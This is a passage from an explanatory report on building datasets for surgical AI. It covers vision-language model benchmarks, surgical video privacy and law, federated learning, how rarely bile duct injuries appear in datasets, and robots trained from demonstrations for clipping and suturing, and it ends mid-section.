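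A modest number of labelled images can greatly improve a model's ability to detect surgical tools. Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, tested three open models on images of robotic prostate surgery. Without surgical training, the best model, Qwen2.5, missed 1,170 of 2,861 instruments. After training on 2,324 labelled frames, it missed 329 but misnamed another 249.

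*SurgAtlas* tested newer models on recognising the phases of cholecystectomy. GPT-5.1 scored 36 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47, against 68 for a much smaller model trained on surgical data. The gap nearly closed on the questions about keyhole surgery that the residents had checked. GPT-5.1 answered 40.4% of these correctly, and the surgical model, which had trained on questions produced by the same process, answered 42.9%. GPT-5.1 led by about ten points on questions about why a surgeon had made a particular manoeuvre. Stronger general models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what such models can do now.

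A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of questions about the same cholecystectomy frames. One version named the instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?" The other identified it only by a box, an arrow, its position or the hand holding it. Five models trained on the first version were 3.7 to 8.0 percentage points less accurate on the second.

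Part of that loss could come from unfamiliar wording, since the models had trained only on questions with names. Shin and colleagues also tested one of the trained models, LLaVA-OneVision, on the original questions without the image, so the wording was familiar. Its score on questions about actions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. With the image restored and the instrument's name removed, it scored 29.7. The model had mostly learned which action usually goes with which instrument. If developers used it to label video, it would tend to record the usual action even when the surgeon was using the instrument for something else.

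## Why are recordings rarely shared?

A hospital that has saved and labelled a video of an operation may still have little reason to share it. Researchers, companies and future patients get most of the benefits of a shared dataset, while the hospital and the people in the recording bear the risks.

It is often unclear who has the right to decide whether to share a recording. According to *Surgery is Thinking*, a hospital can claim a video because its resources and policies produced it, but the patient and the surgeon may also claim access or credit. In interviews for *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording*, 12 of 13 participants thought the hospital should own the recordings, and the patients saw little use in owning the rights. No participant objected to using the videos to develop AI, but participants were less certain about who should be able to watch them.

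### What patients, surgeons and hospitals risk

Seeing their own recording may help patients understand their condition, and all but one of those interviewed favoured giving them access. The risk is that other people will see the video or use it in ways the patient never expected. Consent forms often cover little of this. *Patient rights and consent form language about intraoperative audiovisual recording* examined 70 forms and found only two that discussed hospital ownership. One of those had the patient waive all rights to the recording, including any payment, until withdrawing consent in writing. Only one of the 70 forms mentioned social media, where a clip can spread too widely for anyone to take it back.

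Withdrawing consent is also difficult once a video has entered a training dataset. More than 80% of the panel polled by Eckhoff and colleagues thought patients should be able to revoke rights to their records. To find a patient's video, the hospital has to keep a key linking the anonymised file to a name. Deleting the file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Eckhoff and colleagues think removing that information may be nearly impossible for a commercial product trained on a large dataset, and they question how late in development patients should be able to withdraw.

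Surgeons can use recordings to improve their technique, but they worry about lawsuits. All the medical professionals interviewed for *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording* feared that people could misinterpret events in a video and sue more often. *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* describes such fears as probably unfounded, because video typically protects staff. Eckhoff and colleagues also expect video to clear surgeons more often than it incriminates them, but they note that malpractice cases don't routinely use surgical video, so there is little experience to settle the question. Someone who knows that an operation went badly may also judge the surgeon's decisions too harshly.

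Recording may change how staff behave. Cheikh Youssef and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which irrelevant conversation fell from 4.2% to 1.4% of operating time after a hospital introduced audio and video recording. *Ethics in the operating room* cites some authors who expected recording to improve behaviour and others who warned that it could add stress and harm performance. Continuous evaluation by AI could also discourage teams from taking on high-risk patients, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*.

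To protect privacy, hospitals need to cut parts of a video before sharing it. But *The Next Upgrade for Surgical Procedure-Based Assessments*, a British paper, warns that a court could see such cuts as destroying evidence, and recommends keeping the original permanently. A hospital that follows this advice has to store both versions, which can be expensive. Maier-Hein and colleagues estimate that uncompressed video from a modern two-lens endoscope can quickly exceed 50 GB per operation.

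Hospitals can avoid much of this burden by deleting recordings early. *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* describes a system at Houston Methodist Hospital that films operating rooms to help them run efficiently. The hospital keeps the video for at most 30 days and the sound for at most seven, and neither becomes part of the permanent medical record. This policy limits the hospital's exposure but leaves no recordings for a later research dataset.

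Recordings also have commercial value. Maier-Hein and colleagues report that companies commonly obtain surgical data by contracting with individual surgeons, licensing it from hospitals or offering discounts on their products in exchange. A hospital that publishes its video for free gives up some of its bargaining power with these companies.

### What can identify a person in surgical video

An endoscope inside the abdomen doesn't show anyone's face, so most of the obvious privacy risk comes from when the camera is outside the body, such as before the operation or while someone cleans the lens. It may then film the patient, the staff, or a clock or calendar that shows when the operation took place. Knowing the date makes it easier to identify the patient. Names and times can also appear as text in the video or in the file's metadata, and the audio may include voices.

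Software can find most scenes filmed outside the body. Lavanchy, Vardazaryan and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier*, trained a model, OoBNet, on videos of 12 types of operation. They tested it on 42 other videos, sampled at one frame per second. OoBNet missed 557 of about 39,000 frames filmed outside the body, or 1.4%. It did less well on some hospitals' videos, catching 89% to 99% of these frames across the six centres in the two multicentre test sets. Bloodstained gloves and blood on the lens sometimes made an outside scene look like the inside of the abdomen.

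Lavanchy and colleagues looked through all 557 missed frames, from about 59 hours of video, and found only three in which someone might have recognised a member of staff, and none that revealed the patient's identity or the date. They still recommend that a person check each video before a hospital shares it. The software makes this quicker because missed frames tend to be close to ones it has caught. *Ensuring privacy protection in the era of big laparoscopic video data* describes another open-source program, which was developed on 100 videos of 23 kinds of operation and can work in real time.

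Removing these frames does not remove text from the others. For *Appendix300*, a dataset of appendix removals, researchers also covered potentially identifying text and partly checked the results by hand.

Video of the whole operating room is much harder to anonymise because it is meant to show the people in it. Blurring their faces would leave their voices, builds and ways of moving. Deleting the sound would remove the conversations that researchers need to study teamwork.

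Researchers also need details about patients and surgeons to link videos to outcomes and check datasets for bias, but each added detail makes the patient easier to identify. A rare operation at a named hospital in a known month might be enough to identify someone, even if the video shows only tissue.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the main privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A hospital can generally give researchers identifiable records if the patient authorises it in writing or a review board waives that requirement. HIPAA no longer restricts the data once the hospital has de-identified them, which it can do in two ways. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying the patient is very small. Alternatively, the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more precise than the year, device serial numbers,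 voice prints and full-face photographs, provided it has no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, so it protects staff as well as patients. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. Member states can add their own conditions. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but a video is not anonymous for a hospital that keeps a key linking it to the patient. Patients can withdraw their consent at any time, though this doesn't make earlier uses unlawful.

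Eckhoff and colleagues say it remains unclear how either law applies to a surgical video once someone has removed its metadata and the scenes outside the body. The approval a recording needs also depends on its purpose. Houston Methodist's review board classed its room recording as quality improvement rather than research, and the hospital covers it with a general consent form and signs in the operating rooms. A team that wanted to build a research dataset from the same recordings would probably need separate approval.

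*Appendix300* shows that hospitals can share surgical video legally. The researchers informed patients, or the guardians of children, that they would collect and publish anonymised data. Local law did not require written consent for this, and the ethics committees waived it. But three committees had to approve the project, the first in August 2022 and the last in December 2023, and the dataset came out in June 2026. Researchers in a country that requires written consent could not use this approach without changes.

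### What SAGES recommends

The SAGES recommendations, set out by Eckhoff and colleagues, would allow access to data only for a specific use. Applicants would have to disclose their purpose, how long they needed access and what they expected to achieve. Ethics boards, institutional review boards or patient safety organisations would decide whether to grant access, and the use would have to benefit the public. Hospitals would record who had looked at the data and when. Suitable agreements would allow reuse of video collected for another purpose.

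These recommendations have no legal force, and the panel that wrote them had an interest in the outcome. It consisted of 22 surgeons, 13 engineers or computer scientists and 13 industry representatives. Eckhoff and colleagues acknowledge that future discussions should include patients and lawmakers. Even this panel was cautious about research access. About 90% thought patients should have access to surgical video, but only 37.5% thought researchers should, and fewer still thought industry should. In practice, researchers often have easier access than patients, who may have none.

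Two years later, SAGES's *Minutes Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2025) still listed a framework for data donation agreements and updated governance definitions as work to do. Members also discussed how to persuade trainees to submit videos, and suggested offering feedback on their operations in return. SAGES planned to release the videos for its competition on the critical view of safety to members and then the public in autumn 2025, with a system for handling requests and usage agreements.

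### What companies hold

Manufacturers can offer surgeons an immediate benefit. Medtronic's Touch Surgery can label a video automatically and email it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*. Contributing to a research dataset is less attractive to surgeons because it may not lead to a useful product until years later.

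Intuitive Surgical has access to far more operations than any academic group. Intuitive estimates that surgeons performed 3.15 million procedures with its da Vinci robots in 2025, and Medical Design Briefs reports that more than 1,000 cases a day now enter the company's digital system. If each case lasted an hour, one day's cases would total more than the 780 hours in Open-H-Embodiment. But these figures don't show how many cases include complete video and kinematics, or how many Intuitive can use for training.

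The data from each case are also becoming more detailed. Intuitive's latest robot has instruments that capture more than 1,000 data points per second, according to the company's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures*. An executive told R&D World that Intuitive wants AI to interpret hundreds of thousands or even millions of hours of surgical video.

Intuitive has a clear commercial reason not to share such data. It describes its AI strategy as five layers, from "good data" to "supervised autonomy". If autonomy depends on data that only Intuitive has, releasing them would help its competitors. CMR Surgical contributed recordings of operations on humans to Open-H-Embodiment, so a robot manufacturer can share them, but Intuitive, as the market leader, has more to lose. J&J MedTech (2026) suggests that the greatest barrier to using surgical data may be people's reluctance to share, trust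 and act on them, rather than the technology.

### How hospitals can train a model without sharing video

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own recordings. *Federated Cycling (FedCy)* (Kassem, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) applied it to recognising the phases of an operation.

1. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own videos, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
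3. The hospitals send the changed parameters to the server, but not the videos.
4. The server averages the parameters and sends the new model back for another round.

The standard method, federated averaging, gives more weight to hospitals with more data. If hospital k has nₖ videos and its trained model has parameters wₖ, the new shared model is w = Σ(nₖ/N)wₖ, where N is the total number of videos. Suppose three hospitals have 40, 33 and 80 videos, and one parameter is 1.10, 1.30 and 0.90 in their respective trained models. The weighted average is 1.04, which is closer to the largest hospital's 0.90 than the 1.10 that equal weighting would give.

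Those numbers of training videos come from a real experiment by Kirchner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), described in *Federated Learning for Surgical Vision in Appendicitis Classification*. They ran a competition to grade inflammation of the appendix from 0 to 5, using videos from four German hospitals. The organisers trained models on data from three hospitals and tested them on 29 videos from the fourth. They did all the training on their own computers, keeping each hospital's data separate to imitate a real federation.

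They also trained one model on all the videos pooled together, and another by swarm learning, in which hospitals exchange model parameters without a central server. The F1 score in the table is the average of the scores for each grade, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 100%.

| Model | How it trained | F1 at the fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | All videos together | 26.3% |
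| Best competition entry | Federated | 23.0% |
| Swarm model | Federated, without a central server | 19.0% |
| Other two entries | Federated | 7.8% and 4.8% |

The pooled and swarm models had the same design, so the gap of about seven points between them is the best estimate of how much keeping the data apart reduced performance. The estimate is rough because the test had only 29 videos. When Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly resampled those videos, the pooled model came first in 67% of the samples. The pooled model's low score matters more than the gap, because it shows that unrestricted access to all 153 training videos would not have produced a reliable model. Model design also mattered. The best entry analysed 32 frames together, while the two weakest analysed each frame separately.

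Results were better with more data. *Decentralized, privacy-preserving surgical video analysis with Swarm Learning* used the same model design on 397 appendix operations from six centres. Across three tasks, swarm learning consistently beat training at a single centre and did about as well as pooling the videos. This suggests that keeping data at separate centres may reduce performance less as datasets grow, although the tasks were not all the same. The centres reported practical problems, including hardware failures and poor integration with patient records.

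Hospitals could also use the method for pretraining, before anyone labels their images. In *Federated EndoViT*, Kirchner, Jenke and Bodenstedt (2026) pretrained a model on collections of endoscopic images this way and found that it performed about as well as one pretrained centrally. They stress that the choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, was critical for handling differences between the collections.

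Some federated learning studies use data that are already public. *Spatio-Temporal Representation Decoupling and Enhancement for Federated Instrument Segmentation in Surgical Videos* (2025) simulated its sites with three public datasets and videos from YouTube. Such tests can show whether the training works, but not whether hospitals would agree to take part.

### What federated learning does not fix

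Hospitals perform the same operation differently. *Challenges in multi-centric generalization* compared 70 gastric bypass operations from Strasbourg with 70 from Bern. The Strasbourg operations averaged 111 minutes and had ten phases, while those in Bern averaged 73 minutes and had eight. Strasbourg's surgeons routinely closed gaps in the tissue that holds the bowel in place, but Bern's did not. Averaging the two hospitals' models doesn't give Bern's model any examples of a step its surgeons rarely perform. *UltraFlwr* (2025) reports that surgical datasets also differ in video length, frame rate and how densely they are labelled.

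Tailoring the shared model to each hospital can make it perform worse. When the competition teams trained their models further on a single hospital's videos, some models began giving nearly every patient the same grade. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this to small datasets in which some grades were much more common than others.

Inconsistent labels are harder to correct when no one can see all the videos. In *Appendix300*, a second surgeon graded every case, and 30 of the 330 grades differed from the original by at least three steps on an eight-step scale. A third surgeon then reviewed those cases. In a federation that keeps all video on site, an outside expert could not review disputed cases without access to each hospital's system. The hospitals could agree on written grading rules, but disagreements might still go unnoticed.

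Model updates can also leak information about patients. An update depends on the videos a hospital trained on, so someone who has the model from before and after training can search for images that would have caused the change. This is easiest when the update comes from only a few images. Encryption can ensure that the server sees only the combined updates, and adding random noise makes it harder to reconstruct any one patient's data. But noise tends to make the model less accurate, especially when there is little data.

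Federated learning also requires the hospitals to have the right data. Many don't have the kinematic data from their own robots, so they could not jointly train a policy that requires it. Manufacturers that have this data can train such a policy without federated learning.

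## Which cases are missing even from large collections?

Even if every hospital shared its recordings, most would show operations that went well. Uncomplicated gallbladder removals look much alike, so a thousand hours of video may contain few examples of the situations in which patients are most likely to come to harm, such as heavy bleeding, a duct in an unusual place or a surgeon recovering from a mistake.

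The SAGES panel doubted the value of recording more routine cases. Eckhoff and colleagues note that public datasets already consist mostly of common procedures. They call the benefit of adding many more "questionable" and warn that near-identical recordings can add noise. They want datasets to cover rare and complicated cases. Yet 91.7% of the panel wanted data collection to be as broad as possible.

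These positions conflict less than they seem to. Nobody knows beforehand that a surgeon will injure a duct, so a hospital can capture the injury on video only by recording routine operations too. It can then delete the redundant recordings, as Eckhoff and colleagues expect, but only once the outcome is known. Near misses are harder to find because conventional records omit them, as Mascagni and colleagues point out, so someone would have to spot them in the video.

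### How many operations it takes to see an injury

Examples of rare complications, such as bile duct injury, accumulate slowly. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) studied 737,908 gallbladder removals from 2010 to 2021 in patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It counted only injuries that needed another operation to join the bile duct to the bowel. In the subset used for the comparison, the rate was 0.23% after ordinary keyhole surgery and 0.72% after robotic surgery.

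Cholec80, one of the most widely used public datasets, has 80 videos. If every operation has a 0.23% chance of an injury, the chance that a dataset of this size contains none is (1 − 0.0023)⁸⁰, or 83%. To expect 100 injuries, researchers would need to record 100/0.0023, or about 43,500, operations.

The number of major bile duct injuries in a collection depends heavily on how often they occur. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a rate of 0.1% for planned keyhole gallbladder operations and 0.3% for emergency ones.

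| Injury and operation | Rate | Chance that 80 recordings contain none | Operations needed to expect 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major injury, planned keyhole surgery | 0.1% | 92% | 100,000 |
| Injury needing repair, keyhole surgery on Medicare patients | 0.23% | 83% | About 43,500 |
| Major injury, emergency keyhole surgery | 0.3% | 79% | About 33,300 |
| Injury needing repair, robotic surgery on Medicare patients | 0.72% | 56% | About 13,900 |

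Published rates vary even more than this because studies count different injuries in different patients. The meta-analysis *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* includes a British study of 572,223 patients that counted only injuries needing reconstruction and had a rate of 0.09%. It also includes a New Zealand study with a rate of 3.28% among 183 patients, all of whom had already been treated for bile duct stones.

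Serious bile duct injuries are rare in datasets, but many occur each year. *Computer vision in surgery* reports that surgeons in the United States perform almost a million cholecystectomies a year. At the 0.23% rate for older patients, which may not hold for everyone, that would mean about 2,300 of these injuries a year. A manufacturer or a national recording programme could therefore collect hundreds of examples, while a research group with a few hundred videos might have none.

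Including adverse events of all kinds gives more examples, but they have less in common. Mascagni and colleagues report that such events occur in about 2% of operations, so 80 recordings would contain one or two on average. The events range widely in severity, have no consistent appearance, and often have no clear beginning. Their rarity also makes accuracy misleading, because a program that always output "no adverse event" would be correct for about 98% of operations.

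### What the largest cholecystectomy benchmark leaves out

Some large collections exclude difficult cases on purpose. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for which surgeons donated 1,419 videos over three years, of which 1,000 qualified. The organisers excluded operations in which the surgeon switched to open surgery, removed only part of the gallbladder, or otherwise changed strategy because it was unsafe to continue. They also required a clear view for the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip.

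These rules suit a competition on judging the critical view of safety, but they exclude many operations in which inflammation or bleeding hides the anatomy. Each recording also stops at the first clip, so none shows a surgeon cutting the wrong duct. *When accuracy hides risk* notes that no dataset on the critical view records whether the patient had a bile duct injury.

The donated operations may also have gone better than average. The raters judged the critical view sufficient in 267 of the 1,000 videos, or 27%, whereas the video audits that Mascagni and colleagues cite found it in 9% to 16% of operations. Different scoring rules could explain some of the gap. The selection of videos would also tend to raise the figure, because surgeons chose which videos to donate and the organisers then removed the operations that surgeons had found too dangerous to complete as planned.

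Some important anatomy rarely appears even in videos of ordinary operations. *CasCVS-Net* (2026) describes the hepatocystic triangle and the cystic plate (the tissue between the gallbladder and the liver) as small, rare structures that models struggle to locate and outline. An assessor needs to see both to judge the critical view of safety.

### Why rarity also limits proof of safety

Suppose surgeons use an AI system in n operations and no injury occurs. The true injury rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of n operations without an injury would have only a 5% chance of happening:

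(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 100 operations without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 3%, or 13 times the Medicare rate for keyhole surgery. The rule is less accurate for small numbers of operations. After ten, it gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

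Lowering the bound to 0.23% takes about 1,300 operations without an injury. A system with the same injury rate as surgeons would achieve this only 5% of the time, and one with half their rate about 22% of the time. If one injury occurred, the number of operations needed would rise to about 2,060.

It would take even more operations to show that a system prevents injuries. A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.23% to 0.115%, at the usual 5% significance level. Developers therefore tend to measure something more common, such as whether the software agrees with experts about the critical view. Better agreement might prevent injuries, but measuring agreement alone can't show whether it does.

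A system's performance can be hard to prove even on these substitute measures when the relevant cases are rare. *When accuracy hides risk* calculates how many examples of a given case type developers need to certify a maximum error rate with 90% confidence. Even if the system makes no errors, they need at least 22 examples to certify a rate of 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. The competition's training set has 135 disputed videos, in which only one rater judged the view sufficient. That is enough to certify a maximum error rate of 10% or 5%, but not 1%. Endoscapes2023, another public dataset, has only 20 such cases available for development, too few for any of the three rates.

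The same paper presents a stricter confirmation threshold meant to keep errors on disputed videos to 10% or less. On 39 disputed test videos, the software wrongly confirmed the view in two, compared with eight under the standard threshold. Two errors in 39 is about 5%, but with so few videos the 95% upper bound was 15%, so the test could not show that the software had met the target. The stricter threshold also made the software less useful, because it confirmed only 10% of the sufficient views in time, down from 35%.

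### Which hospitals and patients the data represent

These calculations hold only if future operations resemble those in the test. That is doubtful because existing datasets come mostly from a few academic centres in high-income countries, as Mascagni and colleagues report. *Computer vision in surgery* adds that hospitals in poorer countries often have less access to keyhole and robotic equipment, so they produce fewer recordings. It also finds that few AI systems analyse operations other than cholecystectomy.

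The SAGES competition drew on videos from 24 countries. The 23 countries in the training set supplied an average of 30 videos each, with a standard deviation of 47, so a few countries supplied far more than the rest. Only 47 of the 700 training videos show robotic surgery.

Skew by patient group is harder to measure. Eckhoff and colleagues report that public surgical datasets mostly take no account of bias, and that privacy laws restrict the patient information needed to detect it. Such skew could affect how many injuries a dataset contains. Mullens and colleagues divided patients into three groups by their risk of complications, and found that the injury rate in keyhole surgery rose from 0.15% in the lowest-risk group to 0.33% in the highest. A collection made up mainly of lower-risk patients would therefore contain even fewer injuries than the average rate suggests.

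The competition also tested how well models performed under different conditions. Alapatt and colleagues scored each model on ten subsets of the test videos, which differed in features such as country, camera equipment and the use of a robot. They discarded each model's lowest score and reported the next lowest. The model that did best on this measure scored 59 out of 100, compared with 69 on the full test set. Some of that gap could be due to chance, since the lowest scores on several small subsets will usually fall below the overall score.

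### What happens at a new hospital

In *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of moving a model between hospitals. They collected 114 recordings of robotic prostate removal from London, Milan and Beijing and trained a separate model at each centre to recognise the phases of the operation. They then tested all three models on the same nine London recordings.

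| Where the model was trained | Frames correct at its own hospital | Frames correct in London |
|---|---|---|
| London | 93% | 93% |
| Milan | 87% | 72% |
| Beijing | 89% | 63% |

The surgeons did not all work in the same order. All 39 London operations followed the same sequence. In 27 of the 35 Beijing operations, the surgeon freed the tip of the prostate before cutting through the front of the bladder neck, where the bladder joins the prostate. No London surgeon did this. In all 40 Milan operations, surgeons began work behind the bladder neck before freeing the bladder, the reverse of the usual order in London.

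Errors in some phases were much larger than the average accuracy suggested. Dissection behind the bladder neck averaged 15.9 minutes in the London recordings, but the Beijing model assigned only 2.1 minutes to it. A hospital that used these times to compare surgeons could reach badly wrong conclusions.

Averaging the outputs of the two outside models raised accuracy to 75%, three percentage points above the Milan model alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. The combined model recognised more of the bladder-freeing phase than the Milan model did, but less of the dissection behind the bladder neck.

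With only nine test recordings, the size of these drops is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also could not separate the effect of surgical technique from differences in the training data and image-processing software. *CPKD* (2025) found a similar pattern with a model for endoscopic submucosal dissection, in which a doctor cuts a growth from the lining of the gut. The model did worse on 95 videos from two outside centres than on videos from the paper's own dataset, a gap the paper attributes to different tools and levels of experience.

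Liu and colleagues cite a cholecystectomy study in which models trained on data from several centres lost relatively little accuracy at new ones. This suggests that developers would gain more from adding hospitals than from adding recordings from the same hospital, at least for recognising routine steps. Adding hospitals would still provide few examples of rare emergencies.

### Staging an emergency to record it

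Researchers can produce some rare events deliberately, by generating them in software or, when training robots, by having people demonstrate how to recover from errors. Kugener, Pangal and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of the Simulated Outcomes Following Carotid Artery Laceration Video Data Set*, used human cadavers to simulate this arterial injury. They had reviewed existing surgical video datasets and found none that showed surgeons dealing with complications. They attribute this absence to legal and institutional concerns.

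The SOCAL dataset covers tears in the internal carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Surgeons can cause such a tear while operating through the nose at the base of the skull. This happens in fewer than 0.2% of these operations, so most trainees never see it, but it can cause a stroke or kill the patient.

Surgeons practised stopping the bleeding from a torn artery at training courses between 2017 and 2020. Each worked with an endoscope in a cadaver's head while fluid flowed through the arteries, so the bleeding could block the whole view. Surgeons tried once, received personal coaching and then tried again. The dataset has 147 videos of 75 surgeons, lasting from 46 seconds to five minutes, with records of blood loss and whether the surgeon succeeded. If the injury occurs in 0.2% of real operations, researchers would have to record about 73,500 operations to expect 147 injuries.

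Almost half of the surgeons failed to control the bleeding on their first attempt, and 31 of them succeeded after coaching. Average blood loss fell by 29%. The videos show the same surgeons before and after coaching, so they include both failures and successes. Collections of donated operations often lack this mix.

Kugener and colleagues drew boxes around 65,071 instruments and other objects in 31,443 frames, then trained two standard detection programs. The better one had an average precision of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 for the suction tube but 0.25 for the piece of muscle that surgeons use to plug the tear. Soft objects that blood had discoloured were harder to detect than rigid metal ones, a problem the team did not see in frames without bleeding. A detector tested only on routine video might therefore seem reliable but fail in an emergency.

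The team also tested the better program on three and a half minutes of video from a real patient. The program found 138 of 179 instruments (77%), and 96% of its detections were correct. This shows that some of what it learned from cadavers carries over to living patients. But the video came from one uncomplicated tumour removal, so it did not test the program on real bleeding.

Kugener and colleagues describe the cadaver exercise as highly realistic, and it reproduces the anatomy, the instruments and the way blood obscures the surgeon's view. It can't reproduce how a living patient's blood pressure and clotting respond to the injury or to the surgeon's attempts to stop the bleeding. The surgeons also knew that a bleed was coming and that no patient could die. SOCAL is therefore more useful for studying how to find instruments obscured by blood than for studying how an emergency unfolds or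 whether a particular response would save a patient.

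## What have robots learned from the demonstrations that exist?

Staging mistakes has also helped researchers train robots. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a da Vinci research robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of a pig's gallbladder, partly by showing it how to recover from deliberate errors. The robot then completed this step without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training data.

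### How SRT-H clips a gallbladder

SRT-H divides the work between two policies. A high-level policy turns camera images into plain-language instructions, and a low-level policy turns those instructions into movements of the robot's arms. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy outputs the current task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task otherwise. In one recorded run, the clip applier approached both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to one.

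To train this behaviour, data collectors put the robot in a bad position, such as just after a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover and finish the task. The flag was on for these recordings and off for ordinary ones.

The low-level policy outputs movements relative to the instrument's current position, such as 3 mm forward, rather than fixed coordinates. Nelson and colleagues used the same format for a later model and say it makes a policy less sensitive to where in the workspace the task takes place.

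The demonstrations are now public as *ImitateCholec*, which divides clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other. After each clip or cut, it returns to a starting position so someone can reload the clip applier or change the instrument. The dataset has 13,188 clean demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, from 34 gallbladders. The robot learned the step from less than a day of recordings. The recordings total 21.4 hours, which the paper rounds to about 20, while Nelson and colleagues list the SRT-H data at 17.4 hours.

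### What the demonstrations left out

Before recording began, the team dissected each gallbladder until the duct and artery were clearly visible, so the robot did not have to find them. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The training data therefore contained no examples of the variations most likely to mislead a surgeon.

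Most of the demonstrations were rehearsals, so that the data collectors could record an average of more than 500 demonstrations on each gallbladder. They used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They placed a working clip or made a real cut only in the final recording of each task. The team then edited the movement data for the rehearsed cuts so that the scissors appeared to close completely.

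Two research assistants made all the recordings. One of them made 94%, so the policy mostly copies that person's technique. Neither assistant was a clinician, which makes demonstrations cheaper to collect, but a surgical resident had trained both.

The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing. The policy still performed well when Kim and colleagues tried it on tissue stained with red dye to look like blood, although the training data included no stained tissue. But dye doesn't well up and hide the duct as blood from a torn artery would.

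Eight successes in eight attempts is also a small sample. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 31%, so the true success rate on similar organs could be as low as 69%.

### Why a small model beat larger ones at suturing

Suturing requires finer control than clipping, because the robot has to handle a curved needle and a loose thread with both arms. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a complete stitch in a silicone pad. The robot had to pick up the needle, push it through both sides of a wound, pull the thread through and tie a knot. All four were trained on the same six hours of demonstrations, nearly a quarter of which showed recoveries from errors.

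One of the models, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), learned only from these demonstrations. It predicts a short sequence of movements at a time, which limits how quickly small errors build up. The other three were vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output robot movements. Their developers had already trained them on internet data and large collections of general robot demonstrations. The team ran each model ten times. When a model failed a task, the team reset the scene by hand so the model could attempt the next task.

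| Model | Needle picked up | Needle through wound | Thread pulled through | Knot tied | Complete stitch without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| π0 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| GR00T N1 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Haworth and colleagues suggest that small models may benefit from a small, uniform dataset, and that the da Vinci robot and the task differed too much from those in the larger models' earlier training data. ACT's lead over π0 on the individual tasks was not quite statistically significant.

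More surgical data did not help π0. The team trained one version on 20,000 demonstrations, mostly from the SRT-H gallbladder work, before fine-tuning it on suturing. It succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts at individual tasks, compared with 21 for the standard version and 11 for a version with no previous robot training. These differences are uncertain because each task had only ten trials, but they provide no evidence that training on clipping ducts helps with suturing.

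ACT did well only under the conditions it was trained on. It completed 30 of 40 tasks on the training wound, 18 on wounds of other shapes, 19 under different lighting and 13 after the team swapped the instruments between the robot's arms. It completed no full stitches under any of the changed conditions. All the demonstrations came from one wound on one kind of pad, so six more hours of the same recordings would probably not have prevented these failures.

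The team made the stitches more precise without collecting more demonstrations by drawing dots on the camera image where the needle should enter and leave. This cut the average distance between the intended and actual entry points from 3.2 to 1.3 mm for ACT and from 3.9 to 1.0 mm for π0. Someone had to mark the two points in each existing recording of the needle going through the pad.

General robot training can help with simpler surgical tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a low-cost arm to grasp the loose thread and pull it taut, as an assistant does during stitching. They collected 160 demonstrations, lasting less than an hour in total. In tests on a silicone pad, π0 grasped the thread in 15 of 20 trials and ACT in 10. That gap could be due to chance, but π0 grasped it in 13 of 20 trials with only 64 demonstrations.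 Grasping a thread with one arm is probably closer to the everyday tasks in π0's earlier training than driving a needle with a da Vinci robot is.

More demonstrations did little to reduce the most common error in that study, misjudging the thread's depth. Even with all 160 demonstrations, each model made this error in 20% to 35% of trials. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of judging the distance to a thin, faint thread from the camera images. If they are right, better depth sensing would help more than further demonstrations.

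### What Open-H-Embodiment contains

By 2026, Open-H-Embodiment had given researchers far more surgical demonstrations to train on. The table shows where Nelson and colleagues' contributors recorded them.

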